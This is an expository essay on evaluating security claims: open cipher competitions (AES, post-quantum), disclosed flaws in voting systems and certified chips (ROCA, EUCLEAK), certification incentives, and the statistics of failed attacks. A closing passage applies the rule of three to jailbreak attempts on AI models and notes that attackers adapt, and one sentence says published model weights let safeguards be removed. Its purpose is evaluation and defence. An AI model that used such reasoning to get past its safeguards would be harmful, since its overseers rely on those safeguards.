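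The secrecy had therefore hidden a strength, and for 17 years users could not settle whether it hid a backdoor. The real weakness of DES was its short key, whose length of 56 bits was public from the start. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021) describes a 1977 government workshop that judged 48 bits unacceptable, 56 acceptable and 64 better. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman kept objecting that 56 was too few. In 1997 volunteers with thousands of computers found a DES key in 96 days by trying keys one after another, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine costing about $250,000 found one in 56 hours. A bank that used DES could have estimated in advance when such searches would become practical from the key length and the price of computers, but a railway that used TEA1 could not, because it did not know the real key length.

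### How the AES competition worked

Smid led the search for a replacement at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He writes that after the Clipper chip, any cipher the government designed and evaluated alone would have struggled to win acceptance. NIST also had few cryptographers and no money for outside research. It decided to hold an open contest for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The contest offered fame to the winner and publishable research topics to everyone who attacked the entries.

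NIST announced its plan for the Advanced Encryption Standard in January 1997 and asked for comments on the rules. At a public workshop that April, 73 participants discussed the key sizes, so that nobody could later accuse the government of choosing a short key. The formal call in September required each team to submit a full specification, source code and its own analysis of known attacks, and to let everyone use the cipher for free if it won. By June 1998 NIST had received 21 submissions. Six were incomplete, which left 15 candidates from 12 countries.

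The designers presented their ciphers to 200 cryptographers in California that August, and people in the audience began proposing attacks on the spot. By the following spring, outsiders had published serious attacks on five candidates. NIST's *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) lists them. An attacker could break LOKI97 with about 2⁵⁶ messages and their encryptions. The attack was impractical because it needed roughly an exabyte of data, but a good cipher should not allow anything much faster than guessing the key, which takes 2¹²⁷ attempts on average for a 128-bit key. FROG had weak keys, though only about one in a billion. In HPC, one 128-bit key in 256 had about a billion equivalent keys that encrypted identically.

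Competitors did much of this work, since they had the skill to find flaws and a strong motive to publish them. Lars Knudsen and Vincent Rijmen, who attacked LOKI97, had each helped design a rival candidate, as had the three people who attacked FROG.

In August 1999 NIST cut the field to five finalists: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. These were also the five favourites in an informal poll at the second conference, where Rijndael got 77 votes in favour and one against. Reviewers had another nine months to attack the finalists and sent NIST 37 papers and 136 sets of comments, but nobody broke any of the five.

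Reviewers compared ciphers that nobody had broken by attacking weakened versions. All five finalists scramble data in rounds, as Skipjack does, and a version with fewer rounds is easier to break. The security margin is the number of rounds beyond those needed to resist known attacks, as a percentage of the number needed. In NIST's example, a cipher that needs 10 rounds and has 12 has a margin of 20 per cent. The table applies this formula to the attacks described in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001). It treats the largest number of rounds attacked as the number needed.

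| Finalist | Rounds | Most rounds attacked | Margin | NIST's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 16 core rounds, plus 16 of simple mixing | 5 or 11 core rounds, with or without the mixing | 220% or 45% | High |
| RC6 | 20 | 15 | 33% | Adequate |
| Rijndael (128-bit key) | 10 | 7 | 43% | Adequate |
| Serpent | 32 | 9 | 256% | High |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 | 167% | High |

The figures look more exact than they are. MARS has two figures because reviewers disagreed about which of its rounds to count. The attack on seven rounds of Rijndael needs the encryption of nearly every possible block, so no real attacker could use it. Nechvatal and colleagues also warned that the measure penalises a simple cipher, because more people study it and get further, and favours a novel one that nobody yet knows how to attack. They called any estimate of an unbroken cipher's strength "largely guesswork" and refused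 to rank the finalists by a single number.

NIST chose Rijndael in October 2000, although three other finalists had a higher security rating. Rijndael was fast on every kind of computer, needed little memory and seemed strong enough. Serpent, one of those three, was slow because its designers had used twice as many rounds as they thought necessary.

The choice has held up well. The best published attack on the full cipher with a 128-bit key, from 2011, takes about a quarter of the work of trying every key. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic said its Claude Mythos Preview model had found better attacks on a version of AES with fewer rounds (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). These attacks did not affect AES as people use it.

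Smid's team at NIST never worked out what to do if the NSA privately reported a classified weakness in one of the contest's candidate ciphers. NIST would have had to drop the cipher without explanation, though the contest was meant to win trust by giving reasons for its decisions. NIST discussed this with the NSA, found no good answer, and went ahead hoping it would not happen. The NSA made no such report.

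### Rainbow and SIKE

A large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that now protect most internet traffic, so in 2016 NIST asked for replacements that would resist one. It accepted 69 candidates the following year. Two of them lasted years before someone broke them.

Rainbow was a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Its inventors published it in 2005, and by 2020 it was one of three signature finalists. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, showed that he could recover a secret key at Rainbow's lowest security level in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

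A design can be public for a decade before someone with the right knowledge examines it. SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key, was based on an idea published in 2011. In early July 2022, NIST kept it for a fourth round of study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium posted an attack that broke its lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a 1997 theorem that was familiar to specialists in pure mathematics but to few cryptographers.

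Public review exposed the flaws in Rainbow and SIKE before either became a standard, but a shorter review might have missed them. NIST chose AES 28 months after the submission deadline. At that pace, it would have picked its post-quantum winners in early 2020, when both schemes still looked sound. To guard against a late break, Google and Cloudflare combined SIKE with an established method when they tested it on real internet connections in 2019, so that an attacker would have to break both. Cryptographers call this a hybrid.

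In August 2024 NIST published three standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. A fourth, for the signature scheme FALCON, was still in development in June 2026, according to NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), a page the agency keeps updated. ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FALCON all rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, so one mathematical discovery could weaken all three.

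NIST had faced a similar risk with AES and decided against a backup. Manufacturers did not want to build in a second cipher, and nobody could tell whether a future breakthrough would break that one too. For ML-KEM, NIST did choose a backup in March 2025. It chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices. SecurityWeek reported that NIST planned to issue a draft in early 2026 and the final standard in 2027. But NIST's running list, *Publications* (2017), included no draft when the agency updated it in August 2026, and the backup was still unfinished in December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026).

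NIST is also looking for more signature schemes. Quantum XChange's *NIST Changed the PQC Landscape Again. What Happens When Your Algorithm Changes?* lists nine candidates that entered a two-year third round in May 2026. Four are related to Rainbow. In July, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found an attack that reduces the strength of another candidate, HAWK.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices that drew on the work of unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum attack on some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its running time grows much more slowly with key length than that of earlier attacks. At the key sizes in use, however, it is far slower than those attacks, which are already impractical.

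CIRG, a new group of 21 independent cryptographers, agrees in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack comes nowhere near breaking the standards, but expects someone to improve it soon. The group recommends hybrids and wants NIST to standardise more designs with different foundations. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards. Anthropic still rates both algorithms among the strongest available, but said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in this type of lattice, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Buyers of a secret cipher never get such a warning, because everyone who could give it works for either the seller or an adversary.

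### Swiss Post's voting system

Cryptographers study famous ciphers without pay because breaking one can make their careers. Few would choose to read a voting system's code, so the Swiss government made public review a legal requirement. Before a canton could offer online voting to its whole electorate, the supplier had to publish the source code and the system had to undergo a public intrusion test, in which outsiders try to break in.

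Swiss Post published its code, written by the Spanish company Scytl, in February 2019. Readers had to register and accept conditions on how they reported flaws, though copies soon circulated without those conditions.

In Swiss Post's voting system, several servers take turns shuffling and re-encrypting the votes so that nobody can link a ballot to a voter. A dishonest server could replace votes during the shuffle, so each server has to produce a mathematical proof that the votes that came out are the same as those that went in. Swiss Post claimed that these proofs would expose fraud even if someone had taken over one of its servers.

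In March 2019 Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague showed that a server could forge the proof, which would let it alter votes and still pass the check. The proof uses commitments, which should prevent the server from changing a number once it has committed to it. Scytl's code let the server generate the commitments' settings in a way that could give it a secret means of changing those numbers. Rolf Haenni and Thomas Haines found the same flaw independently. Lewis and her colleagues thought it looked like an honest mistake. Swiss Post said that experts had identified the error in 2017 and that Scytl had failed to correct it fully.

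Later that month the three researchers reported a flaw in another proof, which also affected an older version that four cantons were already using. Swiss Post withdrew the system before the next national vote, in May.

The public intrusion test ran for four weeks during the same period. About 3,200 people signed up, and Swiss Post offered up to 50,000 francs for changing votes without detection. Participants submitted 173 findings. The organisers accepted 16, all minor, and nobody altered a vote or got into the system.

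The two results are consistent because the testers and the code readers assumed different attackers. An intruder on the internet could use the forged proof only after taking over a server. An employee who ran the server, or a spy who had bribed one, could have used it immediately, and the proofs were meant to stop those people. If Switzerland had held only the intrusion test, Swiss Post could have truthfully announced that thousands of hackers had failed. Swiss Post later bought the system from Scytl, reworked it, published the code without the earlier restrictions and set up a permanent reward scheme. Three cantons began using it again in June 2023.

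### Objections to open design

Sceptics point out that publishing a design does not ensure that anyone examines it. The flaw that lets an attacker set back a TETRA radio's clock was in the public part of the standard for more than 25 years. OpenSSL, a free encryption library used by a large share of the world's websites, contained a serious bug called Heartbleed for two years before anyone reported it in 2014. Anyone could have read the code, but OpenSSL had very little money and hardly any full-time staff.

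Publishing a product's design lets outsiders review it, but someone still has to give them a reason to do so. AES got thorough scrutiny because NIST gave reviewers deadlines, conferences and rivals to beat. Schneier says cryptographers often ignore a published algorithm if a company has patented it, because they would be doing free work for the owner. The buyer also has to know that the program on his machine came from the published code, which engineers check using reproducible builds.

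Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator, raises a different doubt because it was a public standard and probably had a backdoor. NIST recommended it in 2006, with the NSA's backing. The standard included two fixed numbers but no explanation of how they were chosen. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose them could have kept a secret third number linking the two. With it, that person could observe about 32 bytes of the generator's output and predict all its later output, including other people's keys. Shumow and Ferguson did not claim that the NSA had done this, and nobody could prove it from the standard. In November, Schneier told readers not to use the generator.

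Critics therefore published a warning about a year after the standard came out, far sooner than outsiders could analyse the secret GEA-1. But RSA Security, a leading encryption company, kept Dual EC as the default in one of its products until September 2013, when newspapers reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to make it the default. NIST withdrew its recommendation in 2014. Open design let outsiders see the danger and protected any buyer who followed their advice, but many buyers relied on NIST's approval and never heard the warning. DES and Dual EC both contained unexplained numbers, which turned out to be a defence in DES and probably an attack in Dual EC, so buyers should ask designers to publish their reasons as well as their algorithms.

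The oldest objection is that disclosure helps attackers. George Stults, a reader of Schneier's newsletter, made a careful version of this argument in 1999. He argued that breaking a cipher everyone uses is worth so much that an attacker can afford special hardware, while a spy agency with too much to decrypt will probably skip an obscure one. Obscurity may protect a small company for a while, but the protection weakens if its product becomes as widely used as TETRA or GSM, and the company cannot find out when an agency has decided the cipher is worth breaking.

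The harm from publishing an attack depends on timing more than Stults's argument allows. When Knudsen and Rijmen published their attack on LOKI97, nobody was relying on it, so they put no one at risk. When researchers publish a break of a transport card that millions of people carry, thieves can use it long before the operator can replace the cards. Researchers usually warn the maker first to reduce this risk. The team that broke TETRA's ciphers alerted the Dutch authorities about a year and a half before publishing. A maker who invites review before the first sale avoids most of this harm. An AI company that publishes a model's weights faces a harder choice, because anyone who has the weights has the whole product and can remove its safeguards.

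### What a buyer should ask

A vendor who says that experts have reviewed its design should be able to name them and show what they wrote. The best reviewers gain from finding a flaw, as the rival teams did in the AES contest. A consultant who is paid by the vendor and not allowed to publish has less to gain. The buyer should also ask which parts the reviewers examined and which attackers they considered, since Skipjack's panel and Swiss Post's intrusion test each left out an important attacker.

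Schneier thought a new algorithm needed five to ten years of study before anyone should rely on it. SIKE was broken after 11 years and Rainbow after 17, so a buyer should also ask how much analysis was done in that time. A long series of papers that each extend an attack by a round or two, as with AES, is better evidence of strength than years with no published results. Recent analysis deserves extra weight, since AI models have begun to find attacks that human reviewers had missed. A buyer who needs to keep data secret for decades can use a hybrid, which combines two algorithms so that a break in one does not expose the data.

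Finally, a buyer can ask what a researcher would gain from breaking the design. The reward may be money, such as the $50,000 Microsoft promised for breaking a reduced version of SIKE, which Castryck and Decru won. Breaking AES would bring lasting fame, and that prospect has drawn far more effort than any vendor could pay for. If a researcher would gain neither money nor fame, or would risk a lawsuit like the one NXP brought over the MIFARE card, the absence of published attacks is almost no evidence that the product is secure.

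## Certification by independent laboratories

Researchers have less incentive to look for flaws in one brand of smart-card chip than in AES, because finding one would bring them far less fame. Banks and governments that buy such chips by the million therefore rely on certification, a formal statement by an authority that a product meets a written standard, based on a laboratory's report. The laboratory sees source code and design documents that the maker keeps from almost everyone else, including the buyer, who receives the certificate and a summary.

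### From government evaluators to vendor-paid laboratories

In 1970 a US Department of Defense task force chaired by Willis Ware reported on how to protect classified information in shared computers. The Ware Report recommended that experts acting for the agency responsible for a computer inspect and test it. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces most security certification in banking to this report. The Ware Report led first to the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which engineers called the Orange Book and which the NSA used from 1985 to 2000 to evaluate products for government use.

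The Orange Book sorted products into classes from C1, which amounted to almost no protection, up to A1, which required formal proof about the design. The class determined which levels of classified information could be kept on the same machine. A B3 system could generally hold Confidential, Secret and Top Secret files together, but not unclassified ones as well.

According to *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, these evaluations often took two or three years, so approved products were usually a generation or two behind the market. They also often cost ten times as much. But the government chose the evaluators, paid them with public money and relied on their work, so it had no reason to want an easy test. The American nuclear weapons programme, and later NASA, gave evaluators an even stronger incentive to find flaws by hiring a competitor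 of the company that had built the system and tying its pay to the number of bugs it found.

European governments wanted to save public money and spare their defence companies a separate evaluation in each country. Under their ITSEC scheme, commercial laboratories did all but the most demanding evaluations, and the vendor paid. Anderson called payment by the vendor a "pernicious innovation", because a vendor would look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. In the mid-1990s the American, Canadian and European governments agreed to replace their national schemes with a single standard, the Common Criteria, and kept the European practice of having the vendor pay.

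The United States has a separate standard, FIPS 140, for equipment and software that encrypts data or stores keys. It has four security levels. As under the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory. Under both schemes, a government body licenses the laboratories, reads their reports and issues the certificates. The Common Criteria's designers expected the threat of losing their licences to keep laboratories honest.

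### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

A company that wants a certificate for a new smart-card chip usually starts from a protection profile, a template of threats and security requirements for one type of product. The company then writes a security target, which applies the profile to its own chip. The laboratory examines only the parts of the chip that the security target specifies.

The security target also sets an evaluation assurance level (EAL). At EAL1 the laboratory only tests that the functions work, while EAL7 requires thorough testing and a formally verified design. A plus sign, as in EAL5+, means that the company has added requirements beyond those of that level. The level describes how rigorously the laboratory examines the product, not how strong the product is, and two products at the same level may have security targets based on very different assumptions about attackers.

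The laboratory checks the company's documents and development process, tests the chip and looks for ways to attack it. The search for attacks is called vulnerability analysis and has its own scale from 1 to 5. The laboratory then reports to a national authority, such as the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) in Germany. If satisfied, the authority issues the certificate and publishes a short report. The process takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023).

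Governments hoped the flexible profiles would attract commercial buyers, and people have used them for systems that identify dustbins and devices that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars. But the Common Criteria do not require evidence that a profile matches the threats a product will face. When doctors in Iceland objected to a national medical database on privacy grounds, its promoters hired a British laboratory to write a profile. Anderson says the laboratory restated the promoters' design in official jargon and ignored flaws already discussed on Icelandic television.

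Anderson still found the profiles useful as checklists to help engineers keep track of many threats. They are less useful to buyers. An early profile for smart cards required the card to resist physical attack, but the admission that competent attackers would still succeed appeared only after about a hundred pages, in language that a lay reader would probably not understand.

### Rating the difficulty of an attack

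Few chips can withstand every attack, so the laboratory has to judge which attacks matter. It scores each one on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment that an attacker would need. A higher total means that the attack requires a more capable attacker. The chip passes if every attack that works requires a more capable attacker than the security target assumes.

The EUCLEAK attack on chips made by the German company Infineon illustrates these factors. Roche (2024) demonstrated it on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites. He recovered a secret key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions, and anyone with that key can make a working copy of the device. The table compares what he needed to develop the attack with what someone would need to repeat it.

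| Factor | To develop the attack | To repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About two years, with long breaks | A few minutes of measurement, then an hour to a day of computing |
| Expertise | Specialist knowledge of chips and cryptography | Still considerable |
| Knowledge of the product | No source code, so Roche inferred the secret algorithm from the emissions | Roche's published account |
| Access | A programmable card with a similar chip to practise on, then a YubiKey | The victim's device, with its case opened |
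| Equipment | Electromagnetic probe, oscilloscope, computer | The same, in a portable version that fits in a backpack |

Because knowledge of the product counts towards the score, a maker earns points by keeping its design secret. The score estimates the time and resources an attack takes, and secrecy does increase them, so rewarding it need not contradict Kerckhoffs's principle. Roche spent the longest part of his project working out how Infineon's code did division. Anderson, who generally favours open designs, accepts in Security Engineering that a proprietary algorithm in a smart card's hardware can significantly increase an attacker's effort.

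A chip loses the points it earned for secrecy when someone publishes the design or the attack, and its certificate may still have years to run. Even a partial disclosure can be enough. When a research team announced a flaw in Infineon chips in 2017, it held back the details for two weeks. *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) presents the episode as a case study of how quickly others can develop an attack from such a limited announcement. A buyer should therefore ask how a chip would score if its design were public. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that authorities recertify products whenever criminals become more capable, as well as when certificates expire.

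### Certified parts in insecure systems

Banks keep their most sensitive cryptographic keys in tamper-resistant computers called hardware security modules. The IBM 4758 was the first product to reach level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140. It had layers of tamper-detecting mesh, hard resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors to protect against physical attack.

But the evaluation did not cover the banking software that ran on the 4758 and decided who could use the keys and how. This software had to prevent any one employee from extracting a strong 112-bit key. It also supported 56-bit keys for compatibility with older equipment, and it did not properly bind together the two halves of a longer key. Mike Bond, then a researcher at Cambridge, showed in 2001 that an insider could combine these two weaknesses to extract the bank's strongest keys without tampering with the hardware. The slowest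 step, a search for short keys, took two days.

The certificate was accurate, since nobody had defeated the tamper protection. But Anderson and Fuloria say most of IBM's customers did not know that it covered only the hardware, and IBM made little effort to tell them. Software companies have limited their certificates in equally convenient ways. Microsoft's Orange Book rating for Windows NT covered only workstations without disks, which few customers used. A certificate for a network camera was based on the assumption that attackers could not connect a device to the local network, so the evaluators probably never tested the camera's network connection.

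Even a system built entirely from certified parts can fail. In 2019 researchers found they could recover secret keys from the Athena IDProtect, a certified smart card, by timing its signatures. The card used a certified cryptographic library from Atmel that offered two sets of functions, one protected against timing attacks and one faster but unprotected. The card's developers had probably chosen the fast set by mistake. Each certificate could be correct for the part it covered, but someone also had to check that the card used the library safely.

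The test can also be too narrow. American standards for high-security locks specified how long a lock had to resist picking, but did not require it to resist bumping, a quick method that uses a specially cut key and a soft hammer. Most high-security locks on the market proved easy to bump open. Anderson and Fuloria say that the lock vendors had in effect written the standards and tested against threats they could easily handle. Underwriters' Laboratories later set up a task force to rewrite the standards.

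The Ware Report anticipated some of these failures. It warned against adding uncertified parts to a certified system and recommended inspecting each installed system separately, including the staff's procedures. Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certificates cover only the design. Visa and Mastercard run their own schemes that include some checks on installed equipment but do not publish the results.

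### PIN terminals and a misleading label

When British banks introduced smart cards for payments, shops needed terminals that could read the card and accept the customer's PIN. A criminal who captured the card's data and the PIN could copy the card's magnetic stripe and use the copy at older cash machines. The banking industry wrote a protection profile under which tampering with a single terminal should cost at least $25,000.

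In 2008 Saar Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson showed that an attacker could tap one of these terminals, the Ingenico i3300, with a paperclip. PINs and card details travelled unencrypted along a line that the paperclip could reach through a small hole in the case, and a compartment at the back had room for a recording device. Criminals had already begun to use similar attacks.

Sellers advertised the terminals as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The three researchers asked for the report and the name of the laboratory, but got neither. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the i3300, but no government authority had reviewed its work or issued a certificate. APACS, the banks' trade association, ran the scheme and kept the results confidential. It called the terminals "Common Criteria evaluated" instead of "certified". Few shopkeepers or cardholders would notice the difference, and some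 vendors ignored it.

GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that oversaw the country's Common Criteria laboratories, disclaimed responsibility because the terminals had no certificate, but it did nothing to stop the banks from using the Common Criteria name. The scheme also kept the laboratory's name and report secret, so GCHQ could hardly discipline the laboratory. This removed the one sanction that might have made it careful.

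Cardholders bore some of the cost. Murdoch and colleagues describe disputes in which banks cited certification as evidence that a customer must have been careless or dishonest, but often would not disclose the certification reports. Without the report, the customer's expert could not tell a court what the laboratory had left out. Banks that can pass losses to customers also have less reason to buy better terminals. Anderson and Fuloria report that British card fraud rose by half in the three years after the new system arrived. They blame the shift of liability to customers, although the rise could have had other causes.

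### Flaws that the laboratories missed

In January 2017 researchers in the Czech Republic, Britain and Italy found a flaw in how Infineon chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key depends on two large prime numbers that the chip must choose randomly and keep secret. Infineon's software chose only primes with a particular structure, which left far fewer possibilities, so an attacker could work out the private key from the public one without seeing the device.

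*ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) put the worst-case cost of breaking a 1024-bit key at $76 in rented computing time. Breaking a 2048-bit key, which should be infeasible, would cost up to about $40,000. It would take about 140 years on a single processor core, or about seven weeks on a thousand cores. The researchers found some 760,000 vulnerable keys in use and thought the true number could be a hundred or a thousand times higher.

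Since at least 2012, the faulty software had been in devices with FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL5+ certificates. Janovsky and colleagues later linked the flaw directly to 16 Common Criteria certificates and found another 119 that referred to those 16. Some of the 119 may cover products that do not use the faulty function.

In a talk in Estonia, where national identity cards had the flaw, Ansper (2017) asked how it could have got through certification, and answered that a certificate does not guarantee security against all known and unknown threats. The security company RSA's blog post *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017) partly defended Infineon on the ground that its method of choosing primes was not an amateur's invention and that the mathematical flaw in it had only just come to light. This is a fair defence against a charge of carelessness, but Nemec and colleagues found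 the flaw by black-box testing, collecting large numbers of keys from smart cards and examining their statistics. A laboratory could have done the same without access to any secret documents.

EUCLEAK went unnoticed for even longer. To sign a message, the chip performs a calculation called a modular inversion on a secret one-time number. In Infineon's software, how long the steps took depended on that number, and the differences showed up in the chip's emissions. Roche estimates that the flaw went undetected for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. The card he practised on had received its own EAL5+ certificate in 2018, according to his conference slides.

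Many of those 80 evaluations were repeat certifications of the same chips, and one chip accounts for seven of them, so they were not 80 fresh attempts to find the flaw. Janovsky and colleagues note that the laboratory that first evaluates a product usually carries out the later evaluations too. An evaluator who had already accepted the inversion code had little reason to question it when the company submitted a minor revision.

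Like the laboratories, academic researchers believed this way of computing an inversion was safe. Roche quotes a 2020 paper which said that experts held this view because nobody had published an attack on the method. The paper also warned that the sequence of steps depended on the input, and it called the method's resistance to attack an open problem. An evaluator who tested only for published attacks would have passed the code, but following up the warning might have revealed the flaw.

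Vendors replied that the attack was difficult. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) rated its severity at 4.9 out of 10 for the company's own login keys, because an attacker needs physical possession, special equipment and advanced skills. Roche agrees that the risk to ordinary users is low and advises them to keep using the affected devices, which still protect against the far more common danger of fake login pages. The evaluations were still inadequate, because a secure chip is supposed to keep its secrets even when an attacker has physical possession of it.

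Roche also made a stronger case for the laboratories, perhaps unintentionally. Infineon offered to send him a chip with corrected software to check. He declined because he could not confirm the correction without the source code, and left the job to the certification laboratories, which have the code.

### How vendors choose laboratories and certificates

Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, even when other people later found flaws in products it had passed. Murdoch and colleagues had still not heard of one in 2012, and they reported that stricter laboratories complained of losing business.

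Authorities have reasons not to punish a laboratory. In the late 1990s France proposed a European standard for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel. Britain and Germany thought it insecure. The French wrote a lenient protection profile and took it to a British laboratory, which knew nothing about smart cards and did not realise that its government opposed the plan. The laboratory approved it. Britain then accepted the standard rather than say publicly that one of its licensed laboratories had got it wrong.

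A laboratory may also try to please its regulator. Anderson describes a British health service trial of two encryption programs. One was designed to let the authorities recover keys, as GCHQ wanted, but it cost £100,000 and did not work. The other, a Danish program without this feature, worked and cost £3,000. A company with a laboratory licence then reviewed the trial and reported the opposite. Anderson suspects that its staff wrote what they thought GCHQ wanted to read. He admits that people call him in only when something has gone wrong, so his half-dozen cases cannot show how often laboratories do this.

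Certificates can also attract dishonest vendors. In 2006 the economist Ben Edelman studied websites that displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an industry scheme that vouched for their conduct. Anderson and Fuloria report that he found certified sites were more than twice as likely as random ones to try to infect visitors with spyware or otherwise violate their privacy. A dishonest site had more to gain from looking trustworthy, and buying the seal was cheaper than changing its behaviour. Economists call this adverse selection, which is closely related to the lemons problem.

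A certificate helps buyers only if it costs the maker of a good product less than the maker of a bad one. A demanding evaluation can achieve this because a weak product fails, and its maker has to pay for repairs and a second attempt. However, a maker that can exclude the weak part from the evaluation pays about the same as an honest competitor. Edelman's result therefore applies most directly to cheap seals that require little testing, and it applies to a Common Criteria certificate only to the extent that the maker can avoid the difficult tests.

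### What thousands of certificates show

Janovsky and colleagues built a tool that collects all published Common Criteria certificates and compares them with the National Vulnerability Database, an American catalogue of known flaws. Of 5,356 active and archived certificates, 362 (about 7 per cent) belonged to products with at least one known vulnerability. This understates how common vulnerabilities are, because the tool found database entries for only 684 of the certified products. About 53 per cent of those had a known vulnerability, but this is probably an overestimate, since products often enter the database because someone has found a flaw in them. About one in ten of the tool's matches were also wrong.

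About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product got its certificate. The most common types were ordinary programming errors, such as writing data past the end of the space reserved for it. They closely resembled those another team had found in open-source software.

Products that were evaluated more rigorously tended to have less severe vulnerabilities. The researchers found a correlation of −0.28 between a product's assurance level and the average severity of its vulnerabilities, and −0.34 for the vulnerability analysis alone. A correlation of −0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in severity rankings, though the researchers call such relationships strong. The number of vulnerabilities hardly changed with the level of rigour.

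This is the best statistical evidence for certification, but it does not prove that the evaluations made products safer. Careful companies may choose demanding evaluations, and only small, simple products can realistically reach the highest levels. The study also did not compare certified products with similar uncertified ones. It left out smart cards, the products that laboratories test hardest, because their makers seldom report flaws to the database. Only two vulnerabilities appeared for them, ROCA and one other, which affected 23 certificates.

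Nobody outside the schemes can count the flaws that laboratories catch. If an evaluator finds a weakness and the maker repairs it before the sale, the laboratory's report normally stays confidential. The public record therefore contains mostly certification's failures, and a critic who lists only those will make certification look worse than it is. The authorities could correct this by publishing how many products failed at the first attempt and why.

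After certification, a company can make minor changes to a product through a maintenance update without repeating the whole evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such updates for products with known vulnerabilities. One left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual to make sure it stayed switched off. Another, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several stated that the flaw lay outside the evaluated part and referred to a confidential document for the reasons.

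### Warning buyers after a flaw

Nemec and colleagues told Infineon about ROCA in February 2017. In June an Austrian company sent a warning through an official European channel. The warning named two affected products and a company that had built them around Infineon's chip, but not Infineon, and Estonia did not recognise that its cards were at risk. The Estonian government learnt of ROCA only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use their identity cards to vote online.

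Even when certification fails to prevent a flaw, the certificates can help people find out which products have it. Estonia's cards had a different chip from the products in the Austrian warning, but the certificates showed that both used the same version of Infineon's software library. Janovsky and colleagues found this connection with their tool, but they already knew the answer, and an expert had to tell the tool what to look for. The discoverers of another flaw, in the chip inside Google's Titan login key, had spent between half a day and a day searching certificates by hand for similar products. The tool took 15 minutes and found 15 more certificates that might be affected.

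After EUCLEAK, the BSI issued new certificates for three Infineon security chips for computers, all with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. When heise asked how customers would find out about affected products, the BSI replied that manufacturers inform their customers where necessary. As in 2017, a warning must pass through every company between the chipmaker and the cardholder. Many older devices cannot accept new software, so their owners will remain exposed until they replace them.

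Certification rules have changed more than the secrecy around evaluations. American laboratories began testing products under FIPS 140-3 in September 2020. The remaining certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, which devices with the ROCA flaw had passed, moved to a historical list in September 2026. The European Union now has its own certification scheme, the EUCC. The sec-certs website lists an Infineon chip under this scheme. The chip's security target, from November 2025, is public, but the laboratory's evaluation reports are confidential.

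Janovsky and colleagues want laboratories to automate more of their tests and publish enough detail for others to repeat them. Independent attackers already allow this kind of checking. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that the security company NCC Group accepted a request in late 2024 to reproduce EUCLEAK. NCC Group could work from Roche's published account, whereas no outsider could have repeated any of the 80 evaluations that the chips had passed.

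## What failed attacks show about strength

When NCC Group set out to reproduce EUCLEAK, it already knew the attack worked. More often, a vendor invites people to attack a product that nobody has yet broken, and advertises the result if they fail. The buyer then has to judge how much their failure shows about the product's security.

### The rule of three

Suppose that attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true success rate were higher than 3/n, n failures in a row would occur less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate, and call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet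 occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication. After 100 operations without one, a surgeon should still allow for a rate of up to 3 per cent.

If 3,000 attempts to jailbreak a model all fail, the upper bound on the attack success rate (here, the share of attempts that succeed) is 0.1 per cent. But an attacker can keep trying, and at that rate 1,000 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). To show that this chance is below 1 per cent, the vendor would need a record of about 300,000 attempts, all of them failures.

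Even this calculation overstates the product's strength, because it relies on the assumption that future attempts will resemble past ones, and attackers learn from their failures. Once someone finds a method that works, they may be able to use it every time and share it with others, so the success rate can jump from almost zero to almost 100 per cent in a day.

The bound also applies only to the kind of attacker who took part. Three thousand attempts by students are weak evidence of how well a product would resist specialists with a new idea, such as the two who broke SIKE.

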